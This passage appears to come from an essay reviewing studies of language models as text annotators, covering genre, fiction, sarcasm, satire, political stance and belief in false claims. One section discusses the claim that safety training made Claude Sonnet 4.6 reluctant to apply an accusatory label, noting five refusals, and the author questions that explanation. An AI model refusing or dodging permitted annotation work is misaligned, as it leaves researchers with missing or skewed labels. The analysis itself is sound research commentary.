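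A prompted model can develop a similar weakness if the prompt contains labelled examples. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, tested this by varying the topic of the examples. They used six genres and took the labels from the source of each text, so anything from a collection of Amazon reviews counted as a review. The model saw a few examples of two genres and then sorted new 1,000-character excerpts between them. In one condition the examples shared the topic of the test texts, and in the other they had as little to do with it as possible. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50:

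| Model | Examples on the same topic | Examples on other topics | Other topics, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

If the examples are a news report about football and an opinion piece about tax, a model can easily treat the difference as sport versus politics. The detailed prompt included instructions to ignore topic and use features such as tone, sentence structure and purpose. This recovered a third of GPT-4o's loss and almost three quarters of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

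These results don't carry over directly to zero-shot labelling, where there are no examples to mislead the model. Roussinov and colleagues also left out descriptions of the genres to test whether models generalise from examples. GPT-4o had presumably already learned what a review is. But anyone who adds examples to a genre prompt should choose them from many topics.

### Newer models on the same task

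*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. Each model got an English prompt with a short description of every label. The genre test used the same 272 English texts, plus 80 each in Slovenian, Croatian and Macedonian.

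X-GENRE still beat most of the prompted models on genre, most clearly on the three South Slavic sets. But on the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, most of the prompted models matched or beat a classifier trained on 13,000 labelled sentences. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were ahead of the trained classifiers overall, though genre was one of their weaker tasks relative to a trained classifier. Their mean ranks over all 14 test sets, which also covered topic, were 2.29 and 2.36, compared with 3.21 for the trained classifiers and 3.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

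Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute this to the labels. Sentiment is broad enough for a model to apply from general knowledge, while genre labels follow specific guidelines that a classifier learns from labelled texts. This is consistent with the previous section, where unwritten annotation conventions hurt Jev's performance.

They also point to the test data. They drew the English texts at random from a web corpus, but chose the South Slavic texts to balance the labels and removed difficult ones before and during annotation. This probably explains why X-GENRE scored so high on the South Slavic sets, but I don't think it explains its lead over the prompted models, since easier texts should have helped them too.

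X-GENRE may lead because the test sets resemble its training data. The Slovenian test texts come from a family of web corpora that also supplied part of GINCO, and the labels follow the scheme that X-GENRE learned. This explanation is less convincing for Croatian and Macedonian, because the training texts were all English or Slovenian. The way the test texts were selected may also have helped X-GENRE. Finding ten or so examples of a rare genre in a web corpus requires guessing each text's genre in advance, and if those guesses came from X-GENRE, the sets would favour texts that it recognises. The sets are also small, and with 80 texts, a score of 0.80 has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

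Some models still used labels that were not on the list. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 did so most often, on 4% of the genre texts, while Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral Medium 3.1 did so on less than 1%. In the 2023 study, the rates were 3% for GPT-3.5 and 0.8% for GPT-4. Their labels included "Interview", "Condolence" and "Religious", which the researchers converted to "Other". "Condolence" may well describe the text better than any label on the list, but it can't be used to count texts by the listed genres.

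GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not consistently beat the older GPT-4o. It was also the slowest model, which matters for large corpora. *CLASSLA LLM Evaluation Dashboard for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, 2026) announced a public dashboard of results for later models that includes genre.

### Fiction

These genre tests provide very little evidence about fiction. The 100 English texts from 2023 included no literary prose or poetry, the 100 Slovenian texts included about one such text, and the later South Slavic sets have roughly ten each. The literary label is also wrong for identifying fiction, since a poem can be literature without being fiction.

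Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, trained classifiers to separate fiction from nonfiction. A program first sorted the words of each text into 40 broad categories, such as body parts, animals or verbs of perception. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each text using only how often each category occurred, without the words themselves or their order.

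| Fiction | Nonfiction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Books since 2001 | Books since 2001 | 0.973 |
| First-person fiction | Memoirs | 0.964 |
| Third-person fiction | Biographies | 0.987 |
| Fan fiction | True stories on Reddit | 0.998 |
| Folk tales | Pages from 19th-century books | 0.991 |
| Pages from older library books | Pages from older library books | 0.886 |

These scores are high for such crude information. Fiction is recognizable mainly by its references to bodies and senses, because characters look, touch and smile more than the people in nonfiction do.

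The classifier's success is compatible with Searle's claim that no property of a text identifies it as fiction, although Piper and Zhou cite him among theorists who denied that fiction is distinctive. Searle's claim is about what makes a text fiction, while the classifier relies on habits that most fiction writers happen to share and that any of them could drop.

In another experiment, Piper and Zhou asked GPT-4 for 100 made-up stories with many historical dates, social groups in place of individual characters, and no descriptions of anyone's body. A classifier trained on pages from contemporary books recognised none of these stories as fiction, though it also recognised only about two thirds of the stories GPT-4 wrote without these restrictions.

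When Piper and Zhou trained the classifier on folk tales and modern nonfiction, it recognised nearly all the stories of both kinds. They conclude that even the disguised stories are easy to detect with the right training data. That may be true, but every test story was fiction, and folk tales outnumbered nonfiction five to one in training. A classifier that labelled everything fiction unless it closely resembled a modern nonfiction book would have scored just as well. Adding true accounts written by GPT-4 to the test would have distinguished the two explanations.

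Several kinds of text remain difficult, or at least untested:

- **Memoir.** The comparison had 1,025 works of first-person fiction and only 229 memoirs, so calling everything fiction would already give an F1 of 0.90 for the fiction label. If the reported 0.964 is the score for that label, it's compatible with the classifier mistaking as many as a third of the memoirs for fiction. Memoirs are among the best evidence of what people value, so losing a third of them would be a serious problem.
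- **Historical fiction.** Piper and Zhou use this term for fiction in old books. The lower score there may have more to do with using single pages than with age, because a classifier trained on 19th-century pages still scored 0.903 on later ones. They did not separately test novels set in the past. The disguised GPT-4 stories suggest that a novel written like a chronicle could fool this kind of classifier.
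- **Fan fiction.** The score of 0.998 comes from comparing stories on a fan fiction site with true stories on Reddit, which differ in much besides being invented. A harder test would compare a fan's story with the same fan's plot summary or essay about the characters, which would share most of their names and events.
- **Short passages.** A separate BERT classifier scored 0.80 on single sentences and 0.90 on five sentences, with equal numbers of fiction and nonfiction. Many posts and chat messages are only a sentence or two long.

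Piper and Zhou did not test prompted models. A large language model could use evidence that word categories leave out, such as a chapter heading or a talking dragon. It may also label a famous novel correctly because the novel was in its training data, so a fair test would need obscure or unpublished texts.

### Role-play in chat logs

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat, a public dataset whose users agreed to share their chats. More than a third involved generating fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction and erotica.

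Much of the fiction comes from heavy users, so it doesn't follow that a third of users write fiction with ChatGPT. One heavy user had more than 30 similar conversations about a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to prevent her parents' forced marriage. People who chat through a research interface may also differ from ordinary ChatGPT users. Still, anyone who uses a log like this to study what people want or believe has to account for the fiction first.

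A request for a story needs two labels, one for the request and one for the story's content. If a user asks for a story about a heroine who wants to prevent a marriage, the user sincerely wants the story, but the wish to prevent the marriage is the heroine's. An annotator that gives each message a single label has to ignore either the request or the fiction.

Role-play is harder to annotate because the user speaks as the character. Suppose a user sets up a scene in which she plays a deserter and ChatGPT plays an innkeeper. Forty messages later she types "I left my unit and I'm not going back". On its own, that message looks like a confession, so the annotator also needs the opening of the conversation. Even that may not be enough, since users can step out of a scene without announcing it, for instance to ask a real question about desertion.

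Users sometimes submit text they didn't write. Gupta and colleagues describe a fan fiction writer who complained on Reddit in April 2025 that a devoted reader had been putting each of her chapters into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one without the two-week wait. In a log of those chats, her chapters would appear as the reader's messages.

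## Irony, sarcasm and satire

An ironic remark often has nothing beyond its wording to mark it as ironic, unlike a novel, which has a cover, or a role-play, which usually has an opening message that sets the scene. The reader therefore has to infer the irony.

Recognizing sarcasm can require both the surrounding conversation and outside knowledge. Under a Reddit post reporting that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Clinton, somebody replied, "I'm officially an atheist now". A reader needs the post, because the reply alone could be a plain announcement. She also needs to know that Freeman played God in the film *Bruce Almighty*. With both, she can see that the words clash with the situation, since hardly anyone loses their faith over an actor's politics. Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, cite this reply as an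 example of sarcasm that their best classifier missed.

The same classifier also flagged sarcasm that probably wasn't there, as in "Cause the whole system is rigged". Gole and Miranskyy take this statement to be sincere because many people believed in 2016 that the US election was rigged. Someone who finds a belief absurd can easily mistake a sincere statement of it for mockery. If annotator models make the same mistake, they will tend to label unpopular opinions as jokes, which would make them less reliable for finding out what people value.

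Some of the context needed to recognise sarcasm is private, and general knowledge can't supply it. A Twitter user thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh. This looks like a fan's message, but the user explained to Oprea and Magdy that the writer had berated them for supposedly lying about a trip to Singapore straight after the signing.

### Sarcasm as meant and as read

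The first section distinguished intended sarcasm, which the writer means, from perceived sarcasm, which readers find. The two differed for many tweets in an older dataset. Its creators collected tweets with and without the tags #sarcasm or #sarcastic, removed the tags, and had people judge whether each tweet was sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 831 of the tagged tweets, and the judges had labelled 486 of these (58%) not sarcastic. They had labelled only 26 of the 1,001 untagged tweets sarcastic.

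Writers have most reason to add a sarcasm tag when the words alone won't make the point, so deleting it removes the cue they were relying on. Some tagged tweets may also have been about sarcasm rather than sarcastic (Oprea and Magdy's example is "#sarcasm annoys me!"), and some judges were probably careless. A moderator can reasonably use the judges' labels to predict how a post will strike its audience, but they are unsuitable for finding out what writers believe, because the judges would read many sarcastic tweets as sincere statements of the opposite view.

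Oprea and Magdy, whose dataset is the source of the sarcasm table in the first section, also had the writers explain why each sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it without the sarcasm, which makes careless or invented answers less likely. Trained sarcasm classifiers that had reached an F1 of up to 0.874 on earlier datasets reached at most 0.364 on this one, while human readers reached 0.62. Part of the classifiers' drop is due to sarcastic tweets being much rarer in this dataset than in some of the earlier ones. The rest suggests that the classifiers had learned the kind of sarcasm that people tag or that annotators easily spot.

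In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) later tested eleven prompted models on six datasets, including iSarcasmEval, in which the writers again labelled their own texts. On iSarcasmEval, GPT-4 Turbo had a zero-shot F1 of 0.398, and several small open models scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Llama 3 8B found every sarcastic text, but its precision of 12.8% implies that it labelled about 297 of the 299 test texts as sarcastic.

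When the prompt included one sarcastic and one non-sarcastic example similar to the text, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 rose to 0.523. Oprea and Magdy's readers scored 0.62, but 19% of the tweets they judged were sarcastic, compared with only about 13% of these test texts. If the readers made errors at the same rates on a set with 13% sarcasm, their F1 would be about 0.53. So GPT-4 Turbo with two examples may have been about as good as ordinary readers at telling what writers meant, provided the two sets of texts are equally hard. It caught 90% of the sarcastic texts, compared with 70% for the readers, but wrongly flagged about 22% of the others, compared with 13% for the readers.

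Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompted models do worse than fine-tuned classifiers, but their F1 scores are weak evidence for this. The prompted models' scores are consistent with F1 on the sarcastic label alone, which favors models that label too much text as sarcastic, while the classifiers' scores look like averages over both labels. On one set of online debates, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters has a higher F1 than RoBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier (0.739 against 0.699), but much lower accuracy (0.592 against 0.701). GPT-4 Turbo with two examples is three percentage points more accurate than RoBERTa on those debates, six points less accurate on a second debate set, and equally accurate on iSarcasmEval.

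In *CAF-I* (Liu, Zhou and Hu, 2025), GPT-4o averaged a macro-F1 of 67.8% zero-shot over four datasets, compared with 70.4% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The average rose to 76.3% when GPT-4o played several roles. One role examined the context and could search the web, one looked for a clash between the expressed emotion and common sense, and one looked for rhetorical devices. These three roles read each other's verdicts, revised their own and voted, and a further role could send the result back once.

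The gain was largest on tweets, where macro-F1 rose from 63.2% to 80.0%. Liu and colleagues took the plain GPT-4o scores from another paper, so differences in setup may explain some of the gain. The web search may also have contributed more than the discussion, since it can supply background that a short tweet leaves out. Zhang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its average F1 by about four points, and they suggest that people grasp sarcasm intuitively rather than through logical steps. That explanation seems too strong if Liu and colleagues' procedure, which is built from such steps, can help this much.

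*SarcasmBench* also lists texts that models got wrong. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all labelled "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" sarcastic, while its reference label is non-sarcastic. Zhang and colleagues think the models reacted to "I just love", which often introduces sarcasm. That's plausible, but most people would probably make the same guess. The writer might really enjoy time apart, or the label might be wrong, and the sentence alone isn't enough to tell which. GPT-4 made the opposite error on a tweet whose writer finds it "honestly so disappointing" to be half Spanish and unable to speak Spanish. The reference label is sarcastic, though the tweet seems sincere. All three models correctly labelled "I just love having grungy ass hair #not" sarcastic, but the hashtag explicitly marks the sarcasm.

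### What 70% accuracy means in a real corpus

Reddit users often mark sarcasm by ending a comment with "/s", and a large public dataset treats this mark as the writer's own label. Gole and Miranskyy used its comments on US politics, half of them sarcastic, and gave the models the thread above each comment. They list results from earlier papers beside their own:

| Annotator | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
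| Majority vote of five people | 0.85 | |
| Llama-2-13b, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average of the five people | 0.83 | |
| Older classifier using pairs of adjacent words | 0.77 | |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), zero-shot | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The fine-tuned Llama 2 is about as accurate as the average person. It was trained on roughly 10,000 comments from the same forum with the same kind of label, so it could learn the habits of people who use "/s". These habits are evidently informative, since a classifier that uses only pairs of words beats zero-shot GPT-4.

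GPT-4's two scores are enough to work out what kind of errors it made. On balanced data, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-sarcastic comments that the model leaves unflagged. This gives two equations:

recall − false-positive rate = 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40

2 × recall / (1 + recall + false-positive rate) = 0.75

The solution is a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.50 (0.89 and 0.49 with the unrounded scores). So GPT-4 caught nearly all the sarcasm but also flagged half of the comments that weren't sarcastic.

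Suppose someone runs the model on 10,000 texts, of which 500 (5%) are sarcastic. It flags 450 of those and 4,750 of the 9,500 sincere texts, so only about 9% of the 5,200 flagged texts are sarcastic. Counting the flags would give a sarcasm rate of 52%. Deleting the flagged texts to get a sincere corpus would cut the share of sarcasm from 5% to about 1%, but would also remove half of the sincere texts.

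This version of GPT-4 is more than three years old, and newer models may well produce fewer false positives, but the same arithmetic applies to any annotator. The fine-tuned Llama 2's scores imply a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 16%, so only about 22% of its flags in the same corpus would be correct, despite its human-level accuracy. For 90% of flags to be correct at 90% recall, an annotator could wrongly flag at most 50 of the 9,500 other texts, or about one in 190.

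Even a sarcasm rate of 5% may be too high for ordinary Reddit comments. Gole and Miranskyy cite an estimate that 0.25% of comments in the full dataset are sarcastic and carry the mark, and another 2.0% are sarcastic without it. At that prevalence, about 4% of GPT-4's flags would be correct. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because GPT-4 flags half of the sincere political comments, which are full of exaggeration and contempt, and it might flag far fewer sincere comments on topics such as laptop batteries. The estimate also implies that almost nine tenths of the sarcasm on Reddit is unmarked, so a test built from marked comments provides little evidence about the rest.

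The number of comments a model flags as sarcastic can also change drastically between versions. Gole and Miranskyy gave three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo the same prompt. The scores imply that the March version flagged about two thirds of the comments, the June version almost none and the November version about 60%. A researcher who tracked sarcasm over that year without fixing the model version would have recorded changes caused by OpenAI's updates.

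GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model for images and text, had the same tendency as GPT-4. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports that it found 97% of the sarcastic items in a set of posts with pictures, with a precision of 59% and an accuracy of 71%, which implies that it also flagged about 47% of the non-sarcastic ones. The prompts may encourage this. In *Small Wins Big* (2026), a test on mixed Hindi and English, the prompts told the models that they were sarcasm detectors and had to detect sarcasm, but didn't define it. A prompt that lists irony as one of several ordinary labels might produce fewer false alarms.

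### When people don't agree either

In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) had 33 people and seven language models rate 100 short texts. They rated 25 of the texts for sarcasm, from 1 (not sarcastic) to 5 (overly sarcastic), and the others for sentiment, political leaning and emotional intensity. The people were mostly academics with doctorates, working in 18 European countries.

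Agreement (alpha) was 0.95 for sentiment among both the people and the models, but only 0.25 for sarcasm in both groups. Most models' own repeated ratings were also less consistent for sarcasm. When GPT-4 rated the same sentences three times in August 2024, the correlation between its ratings was 0.30 for sarcasm, compared with 0.99 for sentiment.

Some of the disagreement comes from the sentences themselves. Bojić and colleagues wrote or adapted them to make sense without context, so annotators had to imagine the situation and could easily imagine different ones. "You've really outdone yourself this time", which they give as an example from the top of the scale, is a compliment when said to someone who has just served a wonderful dinner.

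Alpha also tends to be lower when the items don't differ much, because annotators have less real variation to agree on. People rated the sarcasm sentences 3.75 on average, with less spread than for the sentiment sentences, which probably lowered alpha. An alpha of 0.25 on 25 such sentences therefore doesn't show that people can't agree about sarcasm in general.

Some models apparently found sarcasm in almost everything. Llama 3.1 70B gave an average rating of 4.11 with a standard deviation of 0.31. With so little variation, it can't have consistently rated any sentence 1 or 2, though the set included literal ones, such as one in which a user is delighted with an app's new features. GPT-4 averaged 4.36, well above the human average. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 3.19, so the tendency wasn't universal.

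### Near-perfect scores on synthetic posts

Newer models look far better on ContentBench, which Haman introduced in February 2026. Models had to label each of its 1,000 short posts about academic research as sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, a neutral question or a statement about procedure. The ten best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of the posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6% and GPT-5 mini 99.0%.

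Half of the posts form a set called hard sarcasm, which contains only sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misclassified. Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary computer, labelled 4% of them correctly. A model that always answered "sarcastic critique" would score 100% on this set, so scores on it should be compared with scores on the other half, where the five labels are equally common. The best models did about as well on that half as on hard sarcasm, so they were not simply giving the same answer every time.

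On average, the 59 models that Haman tested correctly labelled 52% of the sarcastic posts in the balanced half and at least 93% of the posts in each other category. One sarcastic post gushes over a trial in which mindfulness before exams raised scores by 0.8 points out of 100 (p = 0.049). Only 11 of the 59 models labelled it sarcastic, and the rest treated it as praise. Weak models seem to miss long, deadpan sarcasm in a respectful tone, whereas GPT-4 made the opposite error on Reddit and labelled political comments sarcastic when they were not. No single correction to a model's irony labels would therefore work on every kind of text.

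ContentBench is easier than real text. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, following a definition of sarcasm as praise that the writer intends as criticism, typically exaggerated praise for weak evidence. Each sarcastic post therefore contains both the praise and what shows it to be insincere. A reader has to know that a gain of 0.8 points is tiny, but doesn't need the thread, the writer's history or knowledge of outside events, such as what happened at a book signing.

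Haman kept only posts that his three strong models labelled unanimously, and in the balanced half that label also had to match what the writing model had been trying to produce. Intended and perceived sarcasm therefore match by design. The unanimity rule removed only 18 of the 518 candidates for the balanced half. The posts were already clear to such models, probably because similar models had written them to be clear. The same rule would presumably discard many more posts from a set of real tweets like those that Oprea and Magdy's readers misjudged.

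Some of the same models do much worse on *CFMS* (2026), a test of sarcasm in posts with images. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 77% of the Chinese items and 72% of the English ones, and GPT-4o on 77% and 79%. The images and the choice of items could account for much of the gap between these scores and those on ContentBench, but 99% on ContentBench doesn't mean that a model has mastered sarcasm.

### Satire

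Satire is also difficult because it copies the form of another genre. *WISE* (2025) describes satirical news as text that imitates real news and uses humour, irony and exaggeration to entertain or criticise, with cues such as an absurd scenario to signal that it is satire. Fake news copies the same form but hides the imitation, so the two can look alike and differ mainly in intent.

The cues are also unevenly spread. A satirical report about a minister might contain nine sentences that would fit in any newspaper and one in which the minister declares war on a roundabout. That sentence can be enough to label the whole article as satire, but an annotator labelling each sentence must also decide whether the other nine count as satire.

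In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) tested models on single sentences. They started with about 13,900 sentences from Romanian satirical and regular news outlets, which people had labelled as satire or factual. They then used software to translate parts of each sentence into English, German, French or Italian, imitating the way many Romanians abroad mix languages.

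In zero-shot tests, GPT-5 mini achieved a macro-F1 of 69.5%, and Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, achieved 68.1%. Older open models scored between 37% and 55%, while guessing would give about 50% if the two labels were equally common. Some of the older models' answers were counted as wrong because they were badly formatted. Fine-tuning raised Gemma 4's score to 77.5% on the full test set and 72.6% on a smaller set that experts had checked.

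These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary satirical articles. The sentences come without the rest of the article, and the dataset replaces names of people, places and organisations with tags. The tags stop a model from learning that certain politicians mostly appear in satire, but they also hide facts a reader would use, since a claim can be absurd about one person and routine about another. One of the four mixing methods replaces half of the words, chosen at random, with translations, often producing sentences that nobody would write. The expert-checked set contains 391 variants of at most 50 original sentences, so small differences between models on it mean little.

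Whole articles can have the opposite problem of making the test too easy. Smădu and colleagues cite work in which satire classifiers had relied on quirks of particular publications rather than on the satire itself. A prompted model might similarly recognise a well-known satirical site's style, or even the article. This is an advantage when the aim is only to label a corpus, and the site's web address is even better evidence. But satirical sites also publish sincere text, such as subscription notices and corrections, and ordinary newspapers publish satirical columns on the same site as earnest ones.

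Smădu and colleagues group GPT-5 mini with frontier models, but it's a small, cheap model that Haman had already tested in September 2025. A short search in October 2026 found no published irony or satire scores for that year's strongest models. It also found no test of satire against sincere opinion, the comparison that matters most for studying values. An opinion column can be as exaggerated and contemptuous as a parody of one. A useful test would pair earnest and satirical columns on the same topic from newspapers that print both, using only columns published after the models' training data ends.

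## Stance and belief

Studies often merge a text's position on an issue, its writer's belief in a claim and the writer's report of what someone else said, but these need separate labels. During the Californian wildfires of early 2025, many people shared a false claim that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in the state. Suppose someone replied, "My neighbour says one couple owns all our water. That can't be right, but nobody should get rich off water." This writer reports the neighbour's claim, doesn't believe it, and opposes getting rich from water.

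The writer of this comment opposes private profit from water. She doesn't believe the claim about the couple, but reports it as her neighbour's. She should be counted among people hostile to private water ownership, but not among those who believe the claim. Researchers studying how far the claim has spread would want to include the neighbour. If they only ask a model whether the comment "supports the claim", it could wrongly answer yes, both because the comment is hostile to wealth and because it repeats the claim almost word for word.

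### Political positions

Prompted models have done well at identifying a writer's political side. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 single tweets by members of parliament in 11 countries and asked it to guess which of two major parties the writer belonged to. He scored the guesses against the politician's actual party, which is a matter of public record. This makes the comparison with trained classifiers fairer, because a classifier gets credit for reproducing human coders' mistakes when those coders supply both the training labels and the test labels.

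Törnberg's United States sample had 250 tweets from each party, posted in the two months before the 2020 election. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields labelled the same tweets, as did ten crowd workers per tweet. The two classifiers were trained on 10,000 other tweets.

| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.934 |
| Majority vote of the experts | 0.860 |
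| Most common answer of the crowd workers | 0.854 |
| Average expert | 0.830 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.808 |
| Average crowd worker | 0.804 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.792 |

GPT-4 also beat both classifiers in each of the other ten countries, though not always by a significant margin. Background knowledge seems to explain much of its lead. One tweet praised a mother "who could soon serve on the highest court in the land". BERT got the party wrong, while GPT-4 answered Republican and explained that the tweet probably referred to Amy Coney Barrett, whom Trump had just nominated. Törnberg rightly warns that such explanations may be rationalisations, but the answers were usually correct.

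Identifying a politician's party is still not the same as identifying their stance. Another politician tweeted a verse from Psalm 100, which takes no position on any policy, and GPT-4 and nine of the ten crowd workers correctly guessed that the politician was a Republican. The guess relies on Republicans quoting the Bible in public more often than Democrats do.

The gap is narrower when a politician writes about a presidential candidate. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) hand-scored 200 tweets by members of Congress for their stance on Joe Biden or Donald Trump around the 2020 election. The scores correlated at 0.87 with whether the writer and the candidate belonged to the same party. In tweets like these, the writer's party usually predicts the stance.

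Griswold and colleagues also tested models on tweets by ordinary users, which two people had scored from −1 (against the candidate) to 1 (for). Without tuning, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.78 with the average human score. The model kept most of its accuracy on tweets that name both candidates, which are a good test of whether a method measures stance or only tone. "Biden will have to clean up after Trump" supports one man and criticises the other, so a single tone score cannot be right for both. On such tweets, the scores of VADER, a program that adds up values for individual words, had essentially no correlation with the human scores for Biden.

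News articles are harder, because journalists seldom take sides openly. Puschmann and Meyer (2026), in *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, compared models with 36,320 human coding decisions on German news. Only 1,320 of those decisions concern stance. For these, five coders each labelled 264 paragraphs about a national speed limit, heat pumps or climate protests as supportive, opposed or neutral. The rest concern easier questions, such as whether an article is political. On that question, a small classifier that Puschmann and Meyer trained was right 91% of the time and GPT-4o 89%.

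On stance, the prompted models clearly outperformed the small classifier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the coders' majority vote on 76% of the paragraphs, GPT-4o on 75% and Llama 3.3 70B on 72%, compared with 62% for the small classifier. With so few paragraphs, these figures have a margin of error of about five points, so the order of the three prompted models means little. The small classifier also had little training data. If Puschmann and Meyer split the stance data as they did the political articles, they trained it on about 211 paragraphs and tested it on the remaining 53 or so. The result therefore doesn't show that prompting beats a classifier with plenty of training data.

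It doesn't show that the models match people either. The coders' alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 across the three topics, which with three labels means that two coders gave a paragraph the same label at least 72% of the time. A typical coder probably agreed with the majority vote more often than that, because a majority vote is easier to match than another individual. The best model may have been about as good as one coder, or slightly worse.

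The benchmark also merges stance with reporting on purpose. Its prompt tells the model that a quoted or mentioned person can express the support or opposition, and that the paragraph counts as supportive or opposed if it echoes that position. A paragraph that gives a minister's objections to a speed limit could therefore count as opposed, whatever the reporter thinks. That is a sensible rule for measuring the slant of coverage, but it makes the labels useless as evidence of what journalists believe. (The next section deals with quotation in more detail.)

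### Belief in false claims

The least favourable results come from a study of belief, *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which collected Reddit comments about three claims that PolitiFact's fact-checkers had rated false or mostly false. One was the claim about Californian water. The others were that Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against Covid, and that a photo proves Kilmar Ábrego García has MS-13 gang tattoos on his knuckles.

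Two annotators labelled 900 comments as belief, fact-check or other, with a kappa of 0.75. For each claim, the final set has 100 comments with each label. In one condition, the prompted models chose from three general labels: "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". In the other, they chose from six labels made for that claim, which Lee and colleagues converted to belief, fact-check or other. For the water claim, "outrage" and "endorse" both counted as belief.

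| Annotator | Macro-F1, general labels | Belief F1, general labels | Macro-F1, specific labels | Belief F1, specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.52 | | |

The scores for specific labels are averages over the three claims. RoBERTa was trained on a few hundred human labels per claim, so the wording of the labels did not affect it.

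Lee and colleagues emphasise the results for general labels. RoBERTa beat every prompted model overall, and no prompted model with reasonable scores on all three labels exceeded 0.34 on belief. A three-billion-parameter version of Llama reached 0.47 on belief, but only 0.19 on "other". The researchers explain that people who correct a claim tend to cite evidence or contradict it outright, while belief is often implicit in anger or sarcasm.

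None of these belief scores is high. Each label applies to a third of the comments, so an annotator that labelled every comment "belief" would have precision 1/3, recall 1 and F1 0.50. RoBERTa's 0.52 is barely better, though it also scores 0.71 on "fact-check" and 0.64 on "other", which that annotator would never assign.

The table also shows how much the result depends on the wording of the labels. With specific labels, all three commercial models scored at least as high as RoBERTa on belief. They still scored lower overall, partly because they put too few comments in "other". Lee and colleagues derived the specific labels by inspecting the annotated comments, so these scores are probably somewhat inflated. Still, the claim that prompted models can't detect belief holds only for the general labels.

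### Whether safety training explains Sonnet's score

Sonnet 4.6 is more capable than Haiku 4.5, yet it scored half as high on belief with the general labels. Lee and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they think made Sonnet less likely to judge that a comment "spreads misinformation" without strong evidence. They cite its refusals as support.

The refusals can't explain the score, because Sonnet refused only five of the 900 comments, and at most those were five of the 300 belief comments. For these five, Lee and colleagues used the labels that an older version of Sonnet gave.

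The results with the specific labels also count against a broad version of the explanation. With these labels, Sonnet had the highest macro-F1 on all three claims, and its belief F1 was 0.72 on water, 0.46 on bleach and 0.47 on the tattoos. The comments and the safety training had not changed, so neither can have prevented Sonnet from recognising belief in general, though safety training could still have made it avoid one accusatory phrase.

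But Sonnet may have taken the phrase literally. The codebook's definition of belief is much wider than "spreads misinformation". It includes public outrage, hostility to billionaires and calls to action for the water claim, and ridicule and political humour for the bleach claim. Someone who writes "boycott these people" is not spreading misinformation in the ordinary sense. Specific labels also helped Sonnet most on the water claim, where "outrage" became an option. Its macro-F1 rose by 0.27 there, compared with 0.13 on the tattoos and a statistically insignificant 0.06 on bleach.

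The other models' scores fit this reading fairly well. With general labels, belief F1 falls as models get larger, from 0.47 to 0.32 to 0.24 in the Llama family and from 0.34 to 0.17 between Haiku and Sonnet. Perhaps stronger models apply the phrase more strictly. Llama 3 70B fits less well, since it scored only 0.09 on the water claim even with "outrage" on the list.

Comments that plainly assert a claim would help separate the two explanations. A model that reads literally should label "they own all the water, look it up" as spreading misinformation, while a model biased against accusatory labels would avoid that label even there. Replacing the label with "treats the claim as true" would improve the biased model's answers on these comments. Lee and colleagues didn't report either comparison, so their explanation remains a guess.

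The codebook makes some of the reference labels ambiguous too. The comment about the neighbour fits "belief" because it is hostile to people who get rich off water, and "fact-check" because it doubts the claim. A joke about bleach might count as "belief", because the codebook includes political humour there, or as "other", because the study lists humour and satire among the typical comments for that label. Lee and colleagues define belief to include propagating a claim, which is reasonable for tracking misinformation, but it means that even a perfect score on these labels would not be enough to establish what people think is true.

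### When fine-tuning helps

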